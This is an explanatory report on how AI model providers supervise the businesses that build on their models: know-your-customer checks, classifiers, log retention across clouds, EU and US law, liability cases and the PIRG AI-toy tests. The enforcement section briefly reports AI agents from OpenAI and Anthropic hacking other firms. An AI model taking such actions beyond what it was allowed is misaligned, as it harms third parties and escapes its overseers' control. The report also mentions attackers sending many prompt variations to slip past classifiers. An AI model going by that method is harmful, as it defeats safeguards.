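# How AI model providers can supervise the businesses that build on their models

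## What a provider can see and control

An AI model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops a large AI model and sells access to it. Providers sell access directly to the public through chatbots, and to businesses that build their own products on the model, such as a tutoring app or a tool that drafts contracts. The provider has no direct contact with the end users of those products and usually has no contract with them, so it has to supervise them mostly through its business customers.

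A provider has several ways to supervise the businesses that build on its models. A know-your-customer check, a term from banking, establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. A usage policy sets out what the models may and may not do for people, and the contract makes it binding. Automated systems called classifiers score requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. As a last resort, the provider can revoke access, either temporarily (suspension) or permanently (termination). Any of these measures can wrongly flag or block a legitimate customer or a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Finance and franchising have long had similar arrangements of delegated authority, in which one firm, the principal, lets another act under its licence or name and is at least partly responsible for what it does. A bank or a franchisor can send an inspector, but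 a model provider can mostly see only the text that passes through its systems, and sometimes it can't see that either.

### One request from end to end

A supermarket chain might use a provider's model to run a household-advice assistant in its shopping app. Suppose a shopper types a question about which cleaning products should never be mixed. The chain has information about the shopper, including a name, an address and years of purchases, while the provider so far knows nothing about them.

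The chain's server puts the question into a longer request. The request begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer writes and the end user never sees. These might set a friendly tone, favour the chain's own brand and rule out medical advice. Earlier parts of the conversation come next, perhaps with some product sheets, and the shopper's question comes last. The server sends the request, with a secret key that identifies the paying account, through the API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's software to a model running on someone else's machines.

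The provider receives the hidden instructions in full but learns about the shopper only what the request contains. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* use one term, "Inputs", for text written by the customer and text written by its users. From the API key, the provider can tell which account is sending requests and how often. It can't see whether the app shows a warning under the chat window, whether children use it, or whether an employee checks the answers. The system prompt gives only the customer's description of itself, which the provider cannot verify from the text. Any customer can write that all its users are trained chemists. The provider therefore has to infer the purpose of a request, and a careful parent and someone who wants to make a toxic gas could ask the same question about cleaning products.

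A provider can use classifiers to check a request before the model answers it, and to check the answer before sending it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. When they block a suspect cybersecurity request during the interaction, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless.

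Then the answer goes back to the chain's server, where the provider can no longer see it. The chain can show it, shorten it, store it, or let other software act on it without anyone reading it. The shopper sees the result and may not know whose model wrote it. Neither company sees what happens afterwards in the kitchen. Anthropic leaves all of this to its business customer, which must judge whether the answers suit its purpose and warn its users to check factual statements themselves.

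Providers have begun to collect the information they lacked about end users. A customer can send a safety identifier, a stable code that distinguishes one end user from another without naming them. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a fuller record that a customer can attach to its requests, with fields such as country and account status. The customer supplies these details, and Anthropic does not verify them. A separate link can take the end user to a verification portal. Such checks support verified access programmes, which give vetted people a model with fewer restrictions in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity. A profile can also represent a company to which the customer resells access, so the chain may include more parties than the provider, the customer and the end user.

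In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models it had released three days earlier: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a sibling model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned only on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls. The episode shows that a provider can cut off users it cannot identify if it is willing to cut off everyone. It is an extreme case because the order took effect at once; with some months' notice, a provider could have collected proof of nationality.

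### Four ways of supplying a model

So far the supermarket has bought its access directly. There are three other common routes, and the provider's position differs in each.

| Way of supply | Who holds the logs | Who can block a request | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The provider, unless it has agreed not to store them | The provider | The provider |
| Through a cloud company | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company, and the provider's classifiers on some models | The cloud company, or the provider through it |
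| Fine-tuning hosted by the provider | The provider, along with the customer's training examples | The provider | The provider |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, after the download |

In every row, the business customer can keep its own logs and block its own end users. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* recommends that customers there log at least the last 30 days of activity, and notes that this doesn't give Google or Anthropic any access to the content.

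**Direct API.** The provider runs the machines, so it could in principle record everything, but it has often promised not to. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. A classifier can still score a request as it passes, but nobody can review the request later. Google, which is both a provider and a cloud company, logs prompts to its ordinary Gemini models only after a classifier has found something suspicious, and customers with a master agreement are exempt even from that by default. Anthropic now requires 30 days' storage for its newest models unless it expressly authorises otherwise, according to its *API and data retention*. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic does this because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight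 variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each variation may look harmless on its own.

**Access through a cloud company.** Many businesses already rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and prefer to buy their AI there too. Providers used to see very little of what these customers did. Under its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's use, but no prompts or outputs (Anthropic, 2024). It could require Google to suspend a customer that broke the usage policy, but it had very little evidence for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could not tell a fraudster from a busy bank from volume alone. Better evidence had to come from Google, outside complaints, or the customer, which had to answer reasonable questions about its identity and use.

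Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that the hosting technology on Amazon's and Google's clouds gives Anthropic no access to a customer's inputs or outputs. This holds for most Claude models, but not for a class of more capable ones. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these, designated between June and November 2026. A customer that uses one agrees that Anthropic may retain and review its traffic, even if it was previously promised zero data retention. Some eligible customers are temporarily exempt, but Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to them.

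That is what the contract permits. What actually happens to the text depends on the cloud:

- **Amazon.** InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's model service, had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, has since dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the text itself for up to 30 days and carries out the human review that the provider demands, and the provider receives none of it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS may question a customer by email and suspend one that breaks the rules or fails to reply.
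- **Google.** Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic, according to Google. Anthropic, however, describes the retained data as staying in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the logs where they lie, but neither company spells this out. They also leave the period a little unclear: Google's documentation gives 30 days, while Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract behind it, allows 60. The addendum also obliges resellers to impose equivalent terms on their own customers, an example of a flow-down duty.
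- **Microsoft.** A customer pays for Claude through Microsoft's marketplace, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic operates, on Microsoft's machines or its own. On Microsoft's machines, flagged text stays there for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI's models in the same shop work differently, since Microsoft sells them itself and Microsoft has its own personnel analyse prompts for abuse.

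Knowing which company bills a customer therefore doesn't reliably show which company monitors its traffic. For the same reason, if a customer splits its traffic between the direct API and two clouds, each company may see only part of it and miss a pattern that would be obvious in the whole.

**Fine-tuning hosted by the provider.** Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, which changes how the model behaves. The customer uploads the examples, the provider's machines produce an altered model, and the customer calls it through the API as before. The provider can inspect the examples, which are a sample of what the customer wants the model to do. But it ran its earlier safety tests on the original model, so it knows less about how the altered one behaves. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), the original developer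 is unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification, and the business that makes the modification may know too little about the underlying model to find them. Checks on the finished model can find some of these risks, and the provider can still switch the model off because it never leaves the provider's machines.

**Downloadable weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a provider publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending requests to the provider. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the provider has no logs that would reveal a breach. The person running the copy can also train the safeguards away. Williams and colleagues note that the risks from modification may be greater when the weights are public. Some monitoring is possible if a customer runs the open model on a cloud service, but AWS exempts OpenAI's downloadable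 gpt-oss models from the storage of flagged traffic that it applies to OpenAI's other models. Requiring storage would achieve little, since a customer who objected could run the same model elsewhere.

### Three kinds of problem

Suppose the supermarket's account starts producing hundreds of scam messages. The chain's managers may be running the scam, they may have bought a badly designed marketing tool, or a shopper may have found a way to misuse the assistant. These cases can look identical to the provider at first, but they call for quite different supervision.

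A customer that intends harm will sign any contract, and it controls both what it declares about itself and what it sends. The provider therefore has to rely on evidence the customer does not control, such as proof of identity and ownership or patterns across its traffic. Revoking access is more sensible than issuing a warning, which mainly gives the customer time to move elsewhere. After that, it is difficult to recognise the same people when they return under another name.

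A careless customer may sell a harmful product without trying to hide anything, as with the AI teddy bear whose conversation was unfit for children. Reading requests one at a time is a weak defence, because an answer that is acceptable for an adult can be unacceptable for a four-year-old, and the provider does not see who is listening. The provider has to ask, preferably before launch, what the product is and who will use it. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish between intentional and unintentional increases in risk. A business can improve a model for a legitimate purpose and also make it better at causing harm. A business that creates risk unintentionally usually wants to keep its access, so a warning with a deadline has a fair chance of working.

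An honest customer with dishonest end users is the hardest to treat fairly. Anthropic holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account and may suspend the customer if any user breaks the rules. If a product has a million users, suspending it over one user's conduct would cut off all the others. To avoid this, the provider needs to know which end user sent each request. It also needs help from the customer, who can close a single user's account and knows far more about the person behind it.

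Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. In these cases the customer has passed the know-your-customer check and has a valid contract, but someone else is sending the traffic. The system that Anthropic announced in response lets eligible customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and sends any alarm to their own staff. This suits a bank whose key has leaked, but it would be useless if the customer itself were misusing the model, because the customer's own staff would receive the alarm.

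## What the law requires of the provider, and when it may be liable

Most of the supervision described so far is voluntary. As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law imposes a general duty on model providers to identify their business customers or monitor what they do. Some narrower duties exist, mainly in the EU. A provider can also be taken to court when a customer's product hurts somebody, so it may have good reason to supervise even where the law doesn't require it.

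### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that businesses build on them. It calls both companies "providers", one of a model and the other of a system. In the supermarket example, the company that trained the model provides the model, and the chain provides the shopping assistant. These are the duties that bear most on supervision:

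| Duty | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give business customers documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones | Required, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Check who customers are | Nobody in general | Voluntary |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Providers of the most capable models | Required, with a voluntary code on how to do it |
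| Guard against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Providers of AI systems that could foreseeably produce them | Required since 2 December 2026 |
| Agree in writing on help for builders of high-risk systems | Those builders and their suppliers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The documentation duty in *Article 53* (European Commission, consolidated text) requires a provider to tell businesses enough about a model's capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own obligations. An annex sets out the minimum the documentation must contain, including the model's acceptable use policies. So the provider must tell the supermarket what the rules are, but Article 53 doesn't make it check whether the supermarket follows them. The customer has to send very little information back to the provider.

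Article 25 deals with high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If the supermarket turned a general-purpose assistant into a recruitment tool, it would take on the full obligations of a high-risk provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The company that supplied the assistant would no longer count as the provider, but it would have to help by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, which a sentence in a usage policy could do. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the builder of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model, and the exemption does not cover that requirement.

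The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

A business that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of a new one. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under Commission guidance of July 2025, only some modifications have this effect. The guidance sets a rough threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Hardly any business customer will come near the threshold, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. The guidance isn't binding, but Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that it will guide enforcement.

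The Digital Omnibus also added the closest thing in the Act to a duty to look for misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct "observed or reported misuse". The European Union lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards. But the ban applies only to AI systems, and a bare model sold through an API may not count as one. If it doesn't, the duty would fall on the business that builds the image app, which would probably rely on the model's safeguards to meet it.

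### The Code of Practice

The Act sets extra requirements for providers of the most capable models, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose models, describes one way to comply. It was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

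Signatories promise to monitor a model after its release. The code's examples of how to do so include logging that protects privacy, collecting information about breaches of use restrictions, and watching public forums for patterns of use. A separate list of possible safeguards includes filtering inputs and outputs and limiting API access to vetted users. A signatory must do "appropriate" monitoring and take the code's examples into account, but it might satisfy the code with user feedback and rewards for people who report flaws, without examining any customer's traffic. The code firmly requires monitoring inside finished products only when the signatory itself provides or deploys them.

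The commitments on serious incidents cover more of what happens in customers' products, because they apply even when a model contributed to the harm indirectly. If a customer's companion app played a part in a death, the provider would have ten days to report it after becoming aware of its model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health. To learn of such cases, a signatory must check sources such as police and media reports, and tell business customers and users how to report incidents. It must keep the records for at least five years.

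The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission has nevertheless said that it prefers to try technical discussions with providers first.

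The first public test of the Act's enforcement concerns incidents at AI companies rather than at their business customers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the AI Office's response in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described that response as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and added that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such conduct. If a customer's product caused trouble, two authorities would usually be involved, because the AI Office supervises the model while a national authority normally supervises a system that another company has built on it. A national authority investigating the supermarket's assistant might therefore have no direct power over the company whose model wrote the answers.

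### Product liability in the EU

Someone injured by an AI product will soon have a stronger claim against the companies behind it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Liability under the new directive is strict, which means an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technical evidence is too complex for the claimant to prove the case in full, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

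The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It also covers components, which can be intangible. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The directive explicitly mentions AI systems but not AI models, though a model that writes an app's answers fits the definition of a component fairly easily.

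Suppose the supermarket's assistant told a shopper to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injured her. She could claim the full amount from either the supermarket chain or the model provider. The provider could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the chain's design or instructions, such as a system prompt that told the model to leave out safety warnings. It would be harder for the provider to argue that the defect arose only after it had supplied the model. Manufacturers can normally use that defence, but not when the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still under their control. A model behind an API runs on machines that the provider controls or has chosen.

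The directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover someone who loses only money to a scam, or an applicant whom a biased recruitment tool rejects. Its recitals also exclude information itself from the definition of a product, so a provider might argue that a false answer is bad information, like an error in a book, rather than defective software. Courts will have to settle this question, which matters a great deal for products that consist mostly of text. Contracts can't remove the injured person's rights, though an indemnity may decide which company finally pays.

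### Customer checks in the United States

The American debate about mandatory identity checks began with computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that under US export controls, a foreign company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them through the cloud, and cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them. They proposed that cloud companies check customers who used more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

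This kind of check needs very little private information, because a cloud company already counts the chip-hours it bills and can spot a huge training run without reading the customer's data. But Egan and Heim meant their scheme to find companies developing powerful models, and they left out the large-scale use of finished models. A business that misuses somebody else's model may need very little computing, and no threshold based on training would catch it.

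In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal relied partly on a 2021 presidential order about foreign abuse of cloud services and partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which weakened the legal basis for the reporting requirement but left the 2021 order in place. By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, and the proposal has no legal force without one.

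Even a final rule in that form would probably not cover most sales of model access. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software of their choosing. A business that sends questions to a model through an API can't do that, since the provider decides what runs. Some providers also offer customers a space in which the model can execute code, and that part of the service might be covered. Otherwise, the rule would apply to a cloud company that rents machines to a model developer, but not to a developer that sells model access to a supermarket.

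US sanctions law forbids American companies from dealing with listed people and organisations, and the government can penalise a company that did so unknowingly. Model providers therefore already have a strong incentive to check their customers against the lists. These checks won't identify a customer who plans to run a scam but isn't on any list.

### Model suppliers in court

The best-known attempt to hold a supplier responsible for another firm's AI product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots on its companion app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had been engineers, alleging that the app's underlying technology came from Google and that Google had supplied the cloud computing it ran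 on.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go forward. She accepted that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing also survived, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google knew of the danger, based partly on Google's own earlier concern about the risks of such technology. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether these allegations were true or enough to make Google liable.

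The decision is a weak precedent for ordinary API sales, because few providers have such close ties to a customer. Most customers sign up online and never speak to the provider's engineers. The component claim would be more plausible against a provider that helps a large customer design its product. This gives providers a reason not to work closely with customers on safety, since doing so may make them look more like participants in the design.

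In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, over rejections by other companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the applicant could proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it part of their hiring decisions. Like the Florida ruling, this decided only that the claim could proceed. The reasoning would extend only weakly to a company that supplies a general model and knows nothing about the applicants, because Workday sells a finished screening tool.

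### Regulating the provider or the customer

Lawmakers who want more supervision than this must decide whom to regulate. Williams and colleagues compare imposing duties on the original developer with directly regulating the businesses that modify its models. They cover businesses that fine-tune a model or add software that lets it do more, but not those that use it unchanged.

Under the first approach, the law could require a provider to vet businesses before letting them modify a model, to monitor the changes, and to report or cut off anyone who makes prohibited changes. The provider would also have to tell businesses about the model's capabilities and limits. Providers are far fewer than their customers and tend to be well resourced, and several say they already do some of this. Some duties would need outside help. For instance, a provider could refuse a customer that had broken the rules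 with another company's model only if somebody kept a central register of offenders.

The drawback is that the regulator has no direct authority over the business that made the dangerous change. A provider that fears penalties may forbid useful modifications or store chat logs for long periods to protect itself. Many of these duties are impractical once the weights are public. Williams and colleagues also note that if the rules bound only the main company, it could evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

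Regulating these businesses directly would let an authority act against them and would tell honest firms what the law expects. But there are many of them, they differ widely, and small ones would find compliance hardest. Some might ignore the rules because they thought enforcement unlikely, and others might know too little about the underlying model to comply. A third option, relying on ordinary negligence law and voluntary guidance, avoids these burdens but leaves victims to prove what went wrong inside a technology they can't inspect.

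Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should issue voluntary guidance in any case, and should include the risks of modification whenever they regulate the original developers. They would reserve direct regulation for the few businesses that start from a regulated model and knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly, or that have other reasons to think their changes created an unacceptable risk. These businesses would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had taken measures to control it.

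This seems a sensible division for dangerous modifications, but it can't simply be extended to customers that use a model unchanged. In those cases, the danger often comes from where the product is used and who uses it, as with the AI teddy bear. A duty to ask about sensitive products would cost providers much less than a duty to monitor every customer, and would probably have brought the teddy bear to the provider's attention.

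### Does liability discourage a provider from looking?

A common objection to making providers liable is that it gives them a reason not to look for harm. If a provider reviews a customer's traffic and finds signs of harm, a claimant can later show that it knew, which would be harder if the provider had never looked. The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires a claimant to prove.

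It is strongest where liability depends on actual knowledge, as it did in the claim that Google had aided wrongdoing. Early internet law had the same problem. In 1991 a New York court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory publication that it had neither reviewed nor known about. Four years later another New York court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards, so the company that tried to keep its service clean was worse off. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

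Negligence law reduces the incentive to leave logs unread, because it also covers what a reasonable company should have known. Ignoring many complaints wouldn't excuse a provider. But what a company could have known depends partly on what records it kept. A provider that stores 30 days of traffic had a chance to notice a pattern, while one that promised zero data retention can say it had no records to examine. Providers may therefore have an incentive not to keep logs at all.

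Under strict liability, the provider gets no such benefit from ignorance. The injured shopper has a claim whether or not the provider knew about the dangerous advice, so the provider gains by finding the fault before anyone gets hurt. Sanctions law works similarly, and in finance a principal often answers for its agents whether or not it was watching. Records still carry some legal risk, because the new EU directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. They can also help the provider, for example by proving that the customer's instructions caused the harm.

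The EU's code partly avoids the trap. Its reporting deadlines start only when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, which on its own would encourage providers not to look for incidents. But signatories also promise to look for them, and the European Commission states in the code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement may reassure a provider dealing with the AI Office, but it wouldn't stop an injured person from using the same facts in a civil case.

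Providers have monitored their most capable models even though knowing about misuse could make them liable. Anthropic's 30-day storage requirement, for example, gave it more evidence of misuse, which could also increase its liability. This risk is more likely to discourage monitoring for everyday harms, where no regulator requires it and discovering misuse may mean losing a paying customer. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive not to look by protecting providers that search for misuse in good faith, while keeping them liable if they find a serious problem and do nothing. The EU already has a rule of this kind for online platforms, which do not lose their legal protection merely because they voluntarily investigate illegal content. Even with such protection, a provider might still become liable because of how much control it exercises over the businesses that use its models, as can happen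 to companies that franchise.

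## Checking who the customer is and what it will build

A provider can start supervising a business before giving it an API key, by asking who is applying, whether the business exists, who owns it, where it operates and what it plans to build. In practice, developers can often start with an email address and a payment card, and face a fuller check only if they ask for a newer model or do something that looks suspicious.

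### The person applying

OpenAI introduced its check, called Verified Organization, in April 2025. To use its most advanced models, a developer had to show a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI supports API access. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and Biometric Update reported that some organisations might not qualify. Because the ID belonged to a person, the check mainly tied each organisation to somebody OpenAI could identify. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the likely reasons included keeping out malicious developers and ensuring that each developer acted for only one client organisation.

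The 90-day limit makes it harder for someone OpenAI has cut off to regain access to its best models. They can open a new account in minutes, but they need a passport or driving licence not already used for verification. The 2025 rule still let one person verify about four organisations a year, and OpenAI has since tightened it. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempts more may lose access. This also affects honest freelancers who manage accounts for several clients.

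OpenAI may also ask for a selfie to compare with the portrait on the document, which makes a stolen passport less useful. Anthropic's check is similar. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies.

Most honest applicants spend a few minutes on verification and give up some privacy, but a few get stuck. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document and refuse scans and digital driving licences. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge had submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the ID. OpenAI rejected it, and the settings page then showed that verification was no longer available to the developer's organisation. OpenAI doesn't override results manually or explain its decisions further,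 though some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic's stated policy is more lenient, offering several attempts and then a help form.

An applicant that OpenAI refuses keeps whatever access it already had. This limits the harm from a mistaken refusal, because a working product doesn't suddenly stop. It also lets a fraudster who fails the check keep using older models. The policy is a reasonable compromise if the main danger comes from the newest models, as it may in cybersecurity, but it doesn't prevent harm from a badly designed toy, which can run well on an old model.

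A successful identity check shows that a real person presented a genuine document, but not what that person wants or who will be using the account next month. People can resell access or get it under another name, and a first-time offender has no record to find.

### The business behind the application

OpenAI now has a separate check for businesses. The applicant may have to supply its exact legal name, address, a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person applying is authorised to do so. OpenAI may compare these with public registers or tax records and screen the applicant for risk. It then approves the application, declines it or asks for more information. Anthropic seems to have added a business check in the summer of 2026. Its instructions in June described only checks on individuals, but by August it was asking for an organisation's legal name, address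 and registration number, plus photo ID from the person acting for it.

An established company can provide all this in an afternoon, but a student society or a start-up that hasn't finished registering may not have a registration number. A firm that trades under something other than its legal name can fail the check because the names don't match.

The check is weakest against people who have prepared for it. In many countries anyone can register a company cheaply within days, so a valid company number proves little about a week-old business. Banks have struggled with such companies for decades, even though their legal duties are much stricter than providers'. A provider learns more from records that are hard to fake, such as several years of accounts, a banking licence or a university's confirmation that an applicant works there.

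### Where the business is and who owns it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limit API access to listed countries. A rule based only on location is easy to avoid, because a company in an excluded country can set up a subsidiary in a permitted one. Anthropic found that companies were doing this, and in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) it extended its ban to organisations controlled from places where it doesn't sell, such as China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic argued that such owners could be compelled to share data or help intelligence services, and could use its models to develop competing ones.

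Indirect ownership can be hard to assess. Suppose a firm in an excluded country owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in Ireland. Multiplying the stakes gives the first firm only 36% of the Irish company, which is below the threshold. But the firm controls the holding company, which controls the Irish one, so Anthropic's broader wording about control probably excludes the Irish company anyway.

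To apply the rule, Anthropic needs information that an ordinary application may not contain. Its list of what an organisation should have ready doesn't include shareholders, and many national registers don't make a company's ultimate owners public. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Their subsidiaries are fairly easy to recognise, but a small company whose real owner uses a nominee is much harder to spot. Asking every applicant for a full ownership chart would burden thousands of firms that aren't concealing their owners.

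Honest applicants can lose more at this stage than at the earlier ones. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) reported complaints from people who said Anthropic banned them as soon as they uploaded Russian passports. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic sells its services. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country and doesn't mention nationality. The company hadn't commented on the complaints. The passports may not have been the whole reason for the bans, since its letter to one user referred to many "signals" of a breach without naming any.

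People with Chinese passports have had mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some kept their accounts after a check, while one passed a review on 31 October but lost access after a second review on 12 November, the day an updated policy took effect. By then Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or account closures. The complaints come from people who lost access, so they can't show how often Anthropic shuts out eligible people. They also concern people who use Claude directly rather than businesses selling products built on it, though a one-person developer may also have only a passport to offer.

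A passport is poor evidence for a rule about location because it establishes citizenship. A residence permit or a tax record would be better evidence of where somebody lives. A provider can also look at where requests come from, but someone who is travelling or using a virtual private network, which hides a connection's origin, may appear to be in the wrong country.

Nationality is occasionally the legal test, as under the US export order of June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the order could also apply to staff who used the models indirectly, for example through a sales platform or an internal tool. Even a provider that had thoroughly checked every business customer wouldn't have known the nationality of the person behind each request.

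### What the business plans to build

None of these checks would have caught Kumma, an AI teddy bear, because a real toy company, FoloToy, sold it openly for $99. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that the bear would discuss sexual fetishes and explain where to find knives. The bear used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after the findings became public.

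PIRG then tested whether providers ask applicants what they are making. Its researchers R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich reported the results in March 2026 in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. A PIRG email, reposted by Giese (2026) in *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?*, cites the report as evidence that AI companies do "almost no vetting" of developers.

The researchers went through the developer sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that they called themselves "PIRG AI Toy Inc." That name alone should have suggested a product for children. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of the companies asked only for basic details such as an email address and a card number. Only Anthropic asked how the applicants meant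 to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC News report, identifies the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's questions therefore didn't prevent the researchers from building the bear. This isn't necessarily a failure, because Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds suitable safeguards, and a chatbot in a test account is not yet a toy on sale. But asking is useful only if the provider acts on the answer. NBC News found that Anthropic required organisations to accept extra guidelines on products for under-18s, but never showed the guidelines to developers who registered as individuals. An inventor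 working alone on a talking toy could have accurately registered as an individual and never seen them.

Google's terms forbid developers to use its models in services that are aimed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to use, but Google didn't ask developers about this when they signed up. PIRG found five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's. Some of these claims may be false, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or said they used both companies' models. Google didn't respond to NBC News. OpenAI replied that its rules on protecting minors apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help enforce them, so it was relying mainly on supervision after sign-up.

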